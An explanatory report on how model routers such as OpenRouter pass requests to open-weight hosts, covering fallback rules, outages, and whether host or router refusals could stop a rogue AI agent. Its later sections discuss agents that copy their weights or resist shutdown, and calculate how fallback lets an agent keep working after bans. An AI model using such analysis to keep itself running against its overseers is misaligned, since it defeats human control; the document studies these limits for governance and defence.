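# Model routers and the power to cut off access to open-weight AI models

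## Open-weight models, inference hosts and the routers between them and their users

A model router is an online service that receives requests for AI models at one address and passes each request to one of many companies that can run the model. The largest by its own description is OpenRouter, which began in New York in 2023. It trains no models and has no data centres, as Allen Au, a columnist for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, points out. It sells customers access to hundreds of models from dozens of companies through one account and one prepaid balance.

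Each of those companies can refuse a customer, and so can the router, but the effects are very different. The difference matters most for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a long series of actions with little supervision. An agent that rents its model can act only as long as a company keeps answering its requests.

### Open weights and the companies that sell them

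A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that determine its abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, so users can reach those models only through the developer or a company it has approved. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, most often from the website Hugging Face. Any company with suitable hardware can then load the weights and sell inference, which means running the model to answer requests. Such a company is a host, which OpenRouter calls a "provider". Hosts charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word.

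DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, shows why people rent a model they could download for free. It has 284 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek V4-Flash*, a product page from Doubleword, which used to host the model. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 284 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. OpenRouter has at least nine separate listings for the April 2026 version, with input prices from about 7 to 21 cents per million tokens and uptimes from 93 to 100 percent. The hosts all start from the same weights, so they compete on price, speed and reliability, but some compress the weights to save memory, which can make the answers worse.

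*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 paper, recommends open-weight models to governments partly because no vendor can withdraw them by policy. The recommendation assumes that a government holds the weights and runs them on its own machines. A customer who rents the same model from a host lacks that protection. Doubleword, for example, retired V4 Flash on 30 October 2026 and stopped accepting requests for it. Other hosts could still sell the model, but Doubleword's customers had to switch models or hosts.

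### Accounts, keys and credits

A customer of a host or a router first opens an account, which is the seller's record of what the customer may use and has paid for. The customer then creates an API key, a secret string sent with every request to identify the account. An API (application programming interface) is the address and format through which one program sends requests to another. Anyone who has a copy of the key can use it to spend the account's money, and the seller cannot tell from the key whether a person, a company's software or an unattended agent sent the request.

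OpenRouter customers pay for inference with prepaid credits, which the company's *Frequently Asked Questions* define as deposits. OpenRouter deducts the cost of each request from the customer's balance, and customers can choose to have it refilled automatically when it drops below a set amount. They can also limit spending on each API key. OpenRouter recommends always setting a limit, because a leaked key or a "runaway agent" could otherwise spend the entire balance and any automatic refills. The keys it creates for new customers during sign-up have a $100 limit and expire after 180 days.

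These arrangements let a seller refuse requests in several ways. OpenRouter returns one error code when a request uses a disabled key and another when the account does not have enough credit. In both cases, the program that sent the request receives no text. A customer can create a new key to replace a disabled one or buy more credit, but cannot do either on an account the operator has closed.

### The path of one request

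A gateway is a single access point between users and hosts that handles keys, billing and usage limits, while a router decides where each request should go. OpenRouter is both. It treats the choice of model and the choice of host to run it as separate decisions. Customers usually name the model and let OpenRouter choose the host. Some gateways, such as LiteLLM, are software that users run themselves, so no outside company controls the access point.

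Suppose an agent runs on its operator's server and uses V4 Flash through OpenRouter. At each step, the agent's program sends OpenRouter the agent's instructions, the record of its work so far, the latest result, the name of the model and the operator's OpenRouter key. OpenRouter checks the key and the balance, then picks a host. By default, it chooses based on price, uptime, the delay before an answer begins and the speed at which the text arrives.

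OpenRouter then forwards the request to the chosen host under its own account with that host. All OpenRouter's customers share these accounts, an arrangement known as shared capacity. The host runs the model and sends the answer to OpenRouter, which passes it to the agent. If the host returns an error, OpenRouter can retry the request at another host, a step called fallback.

The operator thus holds a key that works only at OpenRouter, and OpenRouter holds the credentials that work at the hosts. The operator needs no account with the host and need not know in advance which host will answer. (Customers can also choose to "bring your own key", or BYOK, in which case OpenRouter sends their requests under their own accounts with the hosts.)

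The operator pays OpenRouter, which separately pays the host. Several listings for V4 Flash are priced at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. At those rates, a step with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs about one and a half cents, before any discount for repeated text. OpenRouter deducts that amount from the operator's credits. It adds no markup to the host's price and earns its money from a fee on credit purchases, which Au puts at roughly 5 percent. The host invoices OpenRouter monthly for all the usage that came through the router.

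The host's paying customer is OpenRouter. The host can refuse OpenRouter too. *Provider Integration*, OpenRouter's technical guide for hosts, lists failed payments and rejected credentials among the possible errors. A host can also mark a model as not ready, which takes it off the router for everybody.

### How large OpenRouter is

When OpenRouter announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August 2026, it reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for a community of more than 10 million developers and companies. In early September, its homepage listed the equivalent monthly figure, about 300 trillion tokens, and more than 80 hosts. The homepage now lists more than 500 trillion tokens a month and more than 500 models.

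Weekly figures show how fast the volume has grown. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, published some in October 2026 in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, an article for finance executives. 一色 (Isshiki), an editor at the Japanese technology site @IT, read others off OpenRouter's public chart.

| Period | Tokens per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 0.5 trillion | OnlyCFO |
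| Week of 8 September 2025 | about 4.9 trillion | Isshiki |
| 31 August to 6 September 2026 | about 115 trillion | Isshiki |
| Late September 2026 | 164 trillion | OnlyCFO |

All four figures are based on OpenRouter's own counts, and token counts are a poor measure of how many people use a service or how much work it does for them. Agents resend the same long history at every step, so the same words can enter the total hundreds of times. Free models also raise the total. Isshiki mentions reports that Ox Alpha, a free model from an undisclosed developer, reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its release in August 2026.

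The counts also don't give OpenRouter's share of all model use, because they leave out requests sent directly to a developer or a host, and models that people run on their own machines. For late 2025, Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, put OpenRouter at more than 1 trillion tokens a day, against about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone. They published the study with Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter. OpenRouter's volume has grown more than tenfold since then, so the ratio is out of date, but it gives a sense of how much traffic doesn't go through a router.

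Open-weight models account for about 60 percent of weekly tokens on OpenRouter but only 26 percent of spending, because they are cheap. The number of active pairings of a model with a host rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342. About 77 percent of requests go to models that more than one host serves, so for most requests OpenRouter has another host to use if one refuses.

### Why an agent needs every call accepted

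Agents now produce most of this traffic. According to OnlyCFO, agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, and by late September they accounted for about 131 trillion tokens a week, compared with 18 trillion from people.

An agent of this kind keeps its program, its files and the record of its past steps on a machine that the operator controls, but a host runs the model that chooses each step. The program must send the model a new request for every step, so a task of 300 steps needs at least 300 accepted requests. Once every request is refused, the program may keep running and retrying, but it has no model to choose its next action.

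The same design makes it easy for an agent to keep working when only some hosts refuse its calls. Because the agent sends the relevant history with each request, a second host can take up the task at the next step without having seen the earlier ones. A refusal also erases nothing on the operator's machine, so the agent can resume if someone accepts its calls again a week later.

This dependence interests people who worry about agents whose operators have lost control of them, have set them to do harm or cannot be found. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers future systems that could acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts at shutdown. A catastrophically dangerous system with these abilities could be extremely difficult to shut down. An agent that rents its model is in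 principle easier to stop, because it must keep requesting service from other companies.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that even when an operator controls an agent's prompts, tools and server, the model calls still pass through a vendor, which records them against an account. A vendor that knew which account was responsible could warn the operator, slow the agent down, or suspend or end its service. The paper names OpenRouter as one such vendor. It does not cover agents that run entirely on the operator's own infrastructure, which have no vendor.

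Finding the account is the hard part. The proposed method places a distinctive phrase or other signal where the agent will read it, then asks the vendor to search its logs for a match. This works only if the vendor keeps the text of requests. By default, OpenRouter logs only details such as the time, the model and the number of tokens, although one of its data policies allows that OpenRouter or a host may keep prompts to prevent abuse. A router may therefore be able to close an account but lack the records needed to identify it.

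### One host's refusal and the router's refusal

Companies that serve models are an obvious place to put such controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, reviews proposals for cloud companies to check their customers, keep records and enforce rules. Ansari also notes that rules covering only the largest cloud companies would miss much of the use of open-weight models, because so many others can run them. A router brings some of that scattered traffic together in one place.

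OpenRouter can cut off a customer more completely than any single host can. If one host of V4 Flash turns away an OpenRouter customer, OpenRouter can send the request to another host, and the customer may never notice. But a customer whose OpenRouter account is closed loses that route to every host and every model. The hosts still have the weights, though, and many of them sell directly to anyone who opens an account. How much a closed router account would hinder an agent depends on whether its operator has, or can get, another way to reach those hosts, and on whether the hosts would recognise the customer that the router had just turned away.

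## How automatic fallback moves a request from one host to another

OpenRouter has two kinds of fallback. Host fallback sends a failed request to another company that runs the same model, and OpenRouter applies it to every request unless the customer turns it off. Model fallback sends the request to a different model, but only if the customer has listed substitutes in advance. Host fallback matters more for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, because it lets the agent keep using the same model when one host stops responding.

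### How OpenRouter chooses a host

When a customer names a model and sets no other preference, the router follows a rule published in OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*:

1. Hosts that had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds go to the back of the queue.
2. The router looks at the cheapest of the remaining hosts and draws one at random. A host's chance is proportional to 1/p², where p is its price.
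3. All the other hosts become fallbacks, which the router tries if the chosen host fails.

Suppose three hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Dividing each weight by the total gives the $1 host about 73 percent of first tries, the $2 host 18 percent and the $3 host 8 percent. Squaring the price raises the cheapest host's share, which would be only 55 percent with weights of 1/price.

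The shares change when a host becomes unstable, because the router then makes the draw without it.

| Condition of the hosts | $1 host | $2 host | $3 host |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stable | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| $2 host recently unstable | 90% | tried last | 10% |
| $1 host recently unstable | tried last | 69% | 31% |

In OpenRouter's own example, shown in the middle row, if the $1 host fails, the router tries the $3 host next and the unstable $2 host last. OpenRouter doesn't specify the order when all three hosts are stable and the $1 host fails without warning. The router would have to try one of the other two, and the customer would get an answer as long as either worked. Once the failures at the $1 host became a significant outage, later requests would start at the $2 or $3 host, as in the bottom row.

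The example is close to real prices. The most expensive host of DeepSeek V4 Flash charges about three times as much as the cheapest, so under this rule the cheapest host is about nine times as likely to get a request first.

*Provider Routing* doesn't define a significant outage, while OpenRouter's guide to failover counts any error in the last 30 seconds as one. Taken literally, that rule would rank the busiest hosts last much of the time. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, a page about requests with tools, describes default routing more loosely, as a balance of price against speed, delay and reliability. The percentages above therefore follow from the published rule, and actual traffic may divide differently.

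OpenRouter also keeps a longer record of each host's reliability. Once a host has received 100 requests, OpenRouter calculates its uptime as the share that succeeded, leaving out errors that were the user's fault. A host at 95 percent or more gets normal traffic, and one between 80 and 94 percent gets lower priority. A host below 80 percent serves only as a fallback, so it can still receive a request that every other host has failed to answer.

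### Which errors trigger a second try

Web services report the outcome of a request with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means success, 429 means that the sender has made too many requests, and codes from 500 up mean that something went wrong on the server. OpenRouter's guide to failover sorts the common failures by the kind of fallback that can deal with them:

| Failure | Does OpenRouter try another host? | Does it try a listed substitute model? |
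|---|---|---|
| Server error, timeout or dropped connection | Yes | Yes, if all hosts fail |
| Too many requests (429) | Yes | Yes, if all hosts fail |
| Request too long for the model | No | Yes |
| Refusal by a content filter | No | Yes |
| Malformed request (400) | No | No |
| Bad answer with status 200 | No | No |

The entry for malformed requests seems to conflict with OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, which lists "any error" as a possible trigger for switching models. Both accounts agree on the rest of the procedure. By default, the router tries the hosts of the preferred model before it moves to the next model on the customer's list. It goes through the list once, and if the last model also fails, the customer receives that model's error. The customer pays the price of the model that answered, and the response names that model.

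If an attempt fails before any text has reached the customer, OpenRouter can pass the request to another host. Once part of an answer has arrived, OpenRouter can't switch hosts, because the customer's program already has the beginning of the first host's text. The program receives an error and has to send the request again. This is a small setback for an agent, since its program can repeat the step.

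Customers don't normally see any of this, because an answer from the third host looks much like an answer from the first. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes a routing record that a program can request. The record gives the number of the attempt that succeeded and can list the host and status code of each try.

OpenRouter's policy is to charge only for the attempt that succeeds, although it acknowledges reports of charges for some 429 errors and partial answers.

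Moving to a new host can still raise the price of the next step. Many hosts keep a processed copy of text they have recently read, called a cache, and charge less when the same text comes back. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, a guide to the agent program Hermes Agent, gives the discount as about 75 to 90 percent. It also says that a new host has to read the conversation's entire history at full price. At 14 cents per million tokens, a history of 100,000 tokens costs 1.4 cents to read in full, or 0.14 to 0.35 cents from a cache, so each move would cost the agent's operator about one extra cent. OpenRouter tries to avoid this cost by keeping later requests in a conversation at the same host, which it calls sticky routing.

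### Whether a host's refusal of a user triggers fallback

A host that bans a user is working normally but refuses to serve that user. It usually returns the status code 401, which means that it doesn't accept the credentials, or 403, which means that it understood the request but won't allow it. This case is harder than a refusal by OpenRouter itself. If OpenRouter refuses a request because the customer's key is disabled, no host receives it.

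OpenRouter's published documents don't specify whether it tries another host after a 401 or 403 error. Its failover guide lists server errors, timeouts, dropped connections and 429 errors as reasons to try another host, but doesn't mention 401 or 403. Its error documentation is broader. According to an older version, OpenRouter can retry at a backup host after any error that occurs before text reaches the customer, and the current version says it does so automatically. Neither version lists the status codes that qualify. In the older version's table of errors, only the entry for an invalid or empty response mentions retrying at another host.

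When OpenRouter measures uptime, it counts a 401 against the host, just as it does a server error. This suggests that OpenRouter treats a 401 as the host's failure, so a 401 probably triggers fallback to another host. OpenRouter tracks 403 separately and describes it in its guide for hosts as a geographic restriction. OpenRouter also uses 403 to report refusals under a content policy, whatever code the host originally sent, and those refusals can lead to a substitute model. There is too little evidence to tell whether a 403 from a host also triggers host fallback.

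Other companies are more explicit about which errors trigger a fallback. According to Ramp's *Bring Your Own Key*, which covers a rival router, if a customer's own host key fails with a 401, 403, 429 or server error, Ramp by default retries the same model with its shared key. Hermes Agent, which runs on the user's side of the router, switches to a backup service immediately after a 401 or 403, because repeating a refused request is pointless. After a rate limit or server error, it retries several times before switching. OpenRouter's rule for customers' own keys is less specific, and sends requests to its shared capacity after "a rate limit or failure".

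Hosts can block people who reach them through the router. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a policy block that one end user triggers can affect the whole account of the business serving that user, unless the business labels its users separately. OpenRouter's advice on labels doesn't cover whether another host would take over after a block.

If a refusal triggers fallback, a banned customer loses one host from the queue and may notice nothing. If it doesn't, the customer sees an error every time the router picks that host. In the example with three stable hosts, a ban by the $1 host would stop about 73 percent of the customer's requests, and a ban by the $3 host about 8 percent. The host would also keep its place at the front of the queue, because refusing one customer would barely change an uptime figure that covers everybody's traffic. OpenRouter would therefore keep sending it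 that customer's requests. The customer's other requests would still get through, so the ban would mostly slow down an agent that retried its failed requests.

### Why requests with tools follow a different rule

Most requests from agents describe the tools available to the model. A tool is a function that the agent's program can run for the model, such as a web search or a command that edits a file. To use one, the model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. A misspelled name or a missing bracket can make the call unusable.

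Price-weighted routing sent many of these requests to hosts that handled tool calls badly. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), OpenRouter's March announcement of the new rule, reports that the error rate for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, two models from the Chinese company Z.AI, fell from about 8 percent to about 1 percent under the rule. At those rates, an agent that makes 300 tool calls would have about three faulty calls instead of about 24.

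The gains were smaller for other models. The error rate fell from 5.6 to 3.5 percent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and by 16 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. OpenRouter made these comparisons itself, over about two days, but it had a lot of traffic to draw on, and the drop for the GLM models is too large to be due to chance.

The rule, called Auto Exacto, sorts a model's hosts by speed, the share of their tool calls that are valid, and their scores on two tests that OpenRouter runs repeatedly. Hosts with enough data and no serious weakness go first, followed by hosts with too little data, then hosts that do unusually badly on any measure. Within each group, OpenRouter keeps its usual order, which takes price into account. A cheap host that makes many invalid tool calls can therefore rank below a good one that charges three times as much.

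OpenRouter's current threshold for a bad test score is two standard deviations below a baseline. The baseline is the median score of the model's hosts during roughly the first three weeks of testing. OpenRouter's guide for hosts still lists an older threshold of one standard deviation. According to the same guide, OpenRouter makes no such comparison for models with fewer than four hosts.

Auto Exacto reorders the hosts in the queue without removing any, so an agent refused by the best hosts can still reach the worst. However, if only some of a model's hosts support tools, OpenRouter sends requests with tools only to those hosts.

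The quality rule can also work against sticky routing. OpenRouter may move an agent to a different host mid-task because the new host has become faster or more reliable, and the agent's operator then loses the cache discount. Customers who prefer to keep the discount can go back to sorting by price.

### Settings that shrink the pool

Customers can restrict which hosts a router uses, and each restriction leaves fewer hosts to fall back on. They can limit a request to an allowlist of hosts, exclude hosts with a blocklist, or set a price cap. They can also require a particular numerical precision, or accept only hosts that don't keep prompts. Hosts that miss a customer's speed preference stay available but move down the queue.

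A price cap of $2 removes the $3 host from the three-host example, and the router then sends 80% of first tries to the $1 host and 20% to the other. If the $1 host bans the customer, one host is left. If an allowlist names only the $1 host, the same ban ends the customer's access to the model through the router until the list changes. Turning off fallback has a similar effect even when many hosts are available, because the router may then use only the hosts that the customer has chosen. If the filters exclude every host, OpenRouter returns a 404 error without sending the request.

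Restrictions can add up without anyone intending it. An organisation's account-wide allowlist limits which hosts can serve its requests, and a list attached to a single request can only narrow that set. Blocklists combine, so a host on either the account's or the request's blocklist is excluded. Agent programs can add more restrictions. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* shows how Hermes Agent passes a user's lists to OpenRouter, optionally with different lists for different models. One of its examples allows only OpenAI to serve GPT-6 Astra.

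Although 77 percent of requests go to models with more than one host, fewer could move after a refusal because some customers' settings rule out the other hosts. Customers with strict rules on privacy or quality are the most exposed to a ban by a single host, while those who set no rules have the most hosts to fall back on.

### How far the hosts are interchangeable

Fallback relies on a model working about equally well on every host. OpenRouter tests this for many models by sending the same questions to each host separately. One of its tests, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the other, TAU-Bench Airline, the model plays an airline's service agent, talking with a simulated customer and using tools to look up and change bookings. To pass a task, the model must leave the booking database in the right state and meet other checks.

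*So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) gives the scores, as of 7 September, for version 0731 of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Moustafa runs Olly, an AI assistant that has handled more than 18 million messages, about a third of them with open-weight models through OpenRouter. The scores are averages over 32 days, and all 32 hosts compared served the same weights.

| Host | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
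|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| 27 other hosts | 84.1–90.0% | 70.8–78.0% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |

Most hosts score close to one another, and much of the difference between them may be chance. OpenRouter accepts a TAU-Bench run with as few as 45 tasks. A host that truly passes 75 percent of tasks would often score six or seven points higher or lower on a single run of that size, although averaging several runs narrows the range. Oliva, citing work with the research group Epoch AI, similarly reports that most of the variation between a model's hosts on GPQA Diamond is noise once the model has been available for a while.

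DigitalOcean scored 23 points below DeepSeek on the tool test, a gap much too large for that explanation. An agent that fallback moved from DeepSeek to DigitalOcean would have been using a model with the same name but would have failed about twice as many of these tasks, 42 percent instead of 19. Auto Exacto makes such a move less likely by ranking weak hosts last, but an agent that several good hosts had refused would get closer to the weak ones.

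Compression of the weights explains little of the difference. Moustafa compared the scores with each host's declared precision and found that hosts using four bits per parameter did about as well as those using eight. Oliva found no measurable effect of compression alone on tool calls and attributed most of the problems to parsers, the software that turns a model's raw text into a structured tool call. Each host must configure its parser for each model, so a host can do badly with one model and well with another. DigitalOcean scored 89.6 percent on GPQA Diamond with GLM 5.3 Flash, among the best results for that model. Filtering hosts by precision therefore does little to improve quality and leaves fewer hosts for fallback.

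Test scores also miss some faults. In July 2026 Moustafa sent three simple images to the hosts of two open-weight models that accept images. For MiniMax M3, Venice and Together answered as if no image had arrived, although other hosts of the model could process it. For Qwen3.5 122B, DeepInfra read the letter K as an R and described a red image as blue, while four other hosts got all three images right. Three images are a very small sample, but a host that responds as if it received no image clearly can't handle image requests.

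Broken tool calls can be just as hard to detect. Moustafa found that hosts' parsers sometimes miss a call and leave it in the answer's ordinary text, so the agent's program finds nothing to run. How often this happens varies widely between hosts. OpenRouter records some of these cases but leaves them out of the tool-call error rate it uses to rank hosts. A host can therefore lose calls and keep a good rate, though its TAU-Bench score should be lower. Some answers contain only the model's reasoning.

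All these answers arrive with status 200, so OpenRouter treats them as successes and doesn't try another host. The agent's program has to catch the fault. Moustafa treats an answer with neither text nor a tool call as a failure and sends the request again. Hermes Agent switches to a backup after repeated empty or malformed answers. Neither check would catch the answer from DeepInfra that confidently described a red picture as blue.

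## What router outages show about a single shared entry point

Fallback handles failures at the hosts, but it can't help when the router itself fails, because the router then rejects the request before choosing a host. On three days since August 2025, faults on OpenRouter's side stopped most or all requests to every host at once. These outages were unintended, but they show what would happen to an agent if the router blocked it while the hosts were still working.

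### The outages of August 2025 and February 2026

On 28 August 2025, OpenRouter's database failed. Chris, a member of its staff, wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the database was down for about 45 minutes and that OpenRouter could not look up users or their credits. Without those checks, the whole service stopped. One forum user mocked the company for replacing single points of failure with a centralized one. OpenRouter later said that the outage lasted roughly 50 minutes and disabled fallback along with everything else.

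Two related outages followed on 17 and 19 February 2026, lasting 38 and 35 minutes. OpenRouter (2026) traced both to a cache, supplied by another company, that holds copies of key records so that most requests don't need the main database. The first outage went through two stages:

| Time on 17 February (UTC) | What happened | Share of requests failing |
|---|---|---|
| 5:27 | The cache lost its connections to the database | about 20% |
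| 5:40 | The cache began to recover, but its old entries were no longer valid | 80–90% |
| 6:05 | The cache had refilled | service restored |

The recovery did more damage than the original fault. With no valid entries in the cache, every request needed a fresh lookup, and the database couldn't keep up. When a lookup timed out, OpenRouter sent the customer a 401 error with the message "User not found", although the account still existed.

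A denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic, was under way at the same time. The engineers blamed the attack and strengthened their defences against it. Two days later the cache failed again without an attack, and after six minutes of partial failures almost every request failed for 29 minutes. With the real cause clear, OpenRouter within hours added protections that detect a failing cache and refill it gradually, so that the database doesn't receive every lookup at once. The cache's supplier fixed the underlying fault, and OpenRouter promised a backup cache for longer failures.

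OpenRouter also changed the error code it returns when it can't complete the lookup, from 401 to 503, "service unavailable". The 401 had led some customers to waste time checking valid keys. In February, a program that switches services at the first 401, as Hermes Agent does, could have kept working by moving to a backup outside OpenRouter.

An agent without a backup could still have made some progress on 17 February by retrying, which never works with a disabled key. If 85 percent of requests fail and each try is independent, ten tries give about an 80 percent chance of at least one success. However, the tries may not have been independent, and each one added another lookup for an overloaded database.

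### Incidents since February 2026

The later incidents described by Pingoru, a site that copies companies' status notices, were narrower. Its *Is OpenRouter down?* page records 12 minutes of trouble with chat requests on 26 October 2026. On 14 October, requests that reached OpenRouter through Portland were slow or failed for 42 minutes, until the network company Cloudflare moved the traffic to nearby locations. According to Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History*, an alert about a major outage on 23 July was a mistake that OpenRouter corrected the same day.

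Many of the other incidents didn't affect inference. The longest, in mid-October, delayed customers' logs for 38 hours while models kept responding. Such incidents help explain why published uptime figures differ so much. In late August, canivibe's *Is OpenRouter down?* reported 99.99 percent uptime over 90 days, while Pingoru's figure in late October was 97.14 percent. Pingoru's figure amounts to about 62 hours of disruption, and the log delay alone would account for more than half of that. It therefore understates availability for an agent that only needs responses from a model.

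During 29 minutes of planned maintenance on 5 July 2026, requests and spending limits worked as usual, but customers couldn't buy credits or create, edit or delete API keys, according to OpenRouter's *Scheduled Database Maintenance*. An agent could therefore keep working, while an operator who wanted to stop it by deleting its key would have had to wait.

In late November, errors on OpenRouter affected particular models and hosts, but requests to other models could still get through. Pingoru's *Errors on requests to Meta models* (2026) lists Microsoft Azure as down on OpenRouter on 24 November. On 25 November, OpenRouter identified the cause of errors on Meta's models and contacted Meta. Outages.live's *Errors On Requests To Deepseek Models* (2026) records that OpenRouter was investigating errors on DeepSeek's models later that day.

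### How many hosts it takes before the router sets the limit

A short formula shows how the reliability of the router and the hosts combine. Let R be the probability that the router is working at a given moment, and h the probability that any one host is working. If a model has n hosts that fail independently, the probability that all of them are down is (1 − h)^n. A request needs the router and at least one host, so the probability A that it can succeed is:

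A = R × (1 − (1 − h)^n)

The table uses illustrative values of 99 percent for each host and 99.9 percent for the router.

| Number of hosts | Availability through the router | Time lost in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.901% | 7 hours 55 minutes |
| 2 | 99.890% | 47 minutes 31 seconds |
| 3 | 99.8999% | 43 minutes 15 seconds |
| 20 | 99.9000% | 43 minutes 12 seconds |

Adding a second host reduces downtime far more than adding a third, which saves about four minutes a month. The next seventeen hosts together save only about three seconds a month, because almost all the remaining downtime comes from the router. A customer with only one host would get slightly better availability without the router, at 99 percent.

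The router becomes the main cause of downtime once the share of time that all n hosts are down together, (1 − h)^n, is smaller than the share that the router is down, 1 − R. When hosts are less reliable, it takes more of them to reach that point. If every host were up only 93 percent of the time, like the worst listing for DeepSeek V4 Flash, two hosts would be down together 0.49 percent of the time and three hosts 0.03 percent. The router, down 0.1 percent of the time, would then be the main cause of downtime with three or more hosts.

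OpenRouter's actual uptime is better than the 99.9 percent in the table. The three large outages and the 12 minutes in October add up to about two and a quarter hours in the fifteen months from late August 2025, or 0.02 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out any smaller faults and counts partial failures as complete ones. Even with R at 99.98 percent, the router would be the weaker part with just two hosts at 99 percent uptime each.

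### Hosts that fail together

The formula assumes that hosts fail independently. But companies that look separate to a customer often depend on the same infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one cluster of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted ChatGPT, Perplexity and many other services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Seven months earlier, a fault at Cloudflare caused some requests to OpenAI to time out for about four hours, although OpenAI's own systems were healthy, according to OpenAI's *Cloudflare outage resulted in API requests timing out* (2025).

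Outages can also coincide without an obvious link. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" affected by its outage, but Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

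Two hosts on a router's list may be using the same machines. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that from 28 May to 11 November 2026, a configuration error caused the host Novita to send some requests for MiniMax models, including some from OpenRouter, to MiniMax's own service. A request that fell back from MiniMax to Novita during that period could have gone back to MiniMax, so a fault or refusal there could have made both attempts fail.

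Novita's error became known around the time that the security company Dragos ran a test. Its researchers put trackable web addresses and fake credentials into nearly two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some prompts submitted to hosts in the United States reached Chinese AI organisations. This shows that a customer can't tell from a host's name where a request will go, though it doesn't prove that those organisations ran the models.

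OpenRouter responded by removing three hosts, which ENTER.CO identifies as Together AI, Phala and Novita. A fourth, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests. OpenRouter is now checking whether hosts forward requests to others, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company also stopped counting 125 listings as meeting its standard for keeping no customer data, so customers who require that standard lost more hosts than everyone else. OpenRouter therefore partly controls the number of hosts, n in the formula, which can change within a week.

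Routers can share a point of failure too. On 16 November 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) announced that Hugging Face had replaced the router behind its own inference service with OpenRouter's. A customer with accounts at both companies now has two keys, but language model requests made with either key pass through OpenRouter, so a failure there could stop requests from both.

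OpenRouter's growth also makes each failure more disruptive. It handled about 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026). If that traffic were spread evenly over the month, a 45-minute outage would interrupt about 0.8 trillion tokens, more than OpenRouter handled in a week in January 2025.

### From failure to deliberate refusal

The same arithmetic applies to bans, but with different probabilities. A host that is down 1 percent of the time might refuse a known abuser far more often. Suppose, for illustration, that each host independently refuses a particular customer with probability r = 0.5. All n hosts then refuse with probability r^n. A third host adds little protection against outages, but it takes ten hosts to reduce the chance that all of them refuse the customer to about one in a thousand, and 20 to reduce it to about one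 in a million.

Now add a probability c that all the hosts refuse together, for example because they use the same blocklist or obey the same government order. If no common decision occurs, they choose independently as before. The probability that every host refuses is then:

c + (1 − c) × r^n

The last column of the table uses an invented value of 0.2 for c.

| Number of hosts | All refuse, independent decisions only | All refuse, with c = 0.2 |
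|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 20.0% |

Adding hosts can't bring the last column below 20 percent. With 20 hosts, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a common decision would be about a thousand times the chance that they all refused independently. An estimate of whether bans by hosts could stop an agent therefore depends mostly on c, the chance of a common decision, which is also the hardest number to measure. The outages above are weak evidence about c, because companies that share a data centre may have different policies on abuse.

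Listings can also be partly independent. If 20 listings depended on only five companies, and each company independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing access, the probability that all 20 would be refused would be 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. Counting the names on a router's list can therefore make an agent's access look much safer than it is.

The router's own decision works like R in the first formula. If v is the probability that the router closes the customer's account, and its decision is independent of the hosts', the customer keeps access through the router with probability:

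(1 − v) × (1 − c) × (1 − r^n)

With 20 hosts, c = 0.2 and an invented value of 0.1 for v, the result is 72 percent. Adding hosts would barely raise it, because they improve only the last factor, which is already almost 1.

### Where the comparison with outages fails

Probability means a share of time in the availability formula, but in the refusal formula it means the chance of an event that may be permanent. If R is 99.9 percent, every customer loses service for about 43 minutes a month and then gets it back. If v were 0.1 percent, one customer in a thousand would lose their account and the rest would lose nothing. An agent's operator can plan to wait out an outage, since OpenRouter's large outages all ended within an hour.

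The router's staff also have opposite aims in an outage and a revocation. On 17 February, an internal alarm went off within a minute of the first failures customers noticed, and engineers began working to restore service. After a revocation, the staff have a reason to keep the account closed, and other customers have nothing to complain about.

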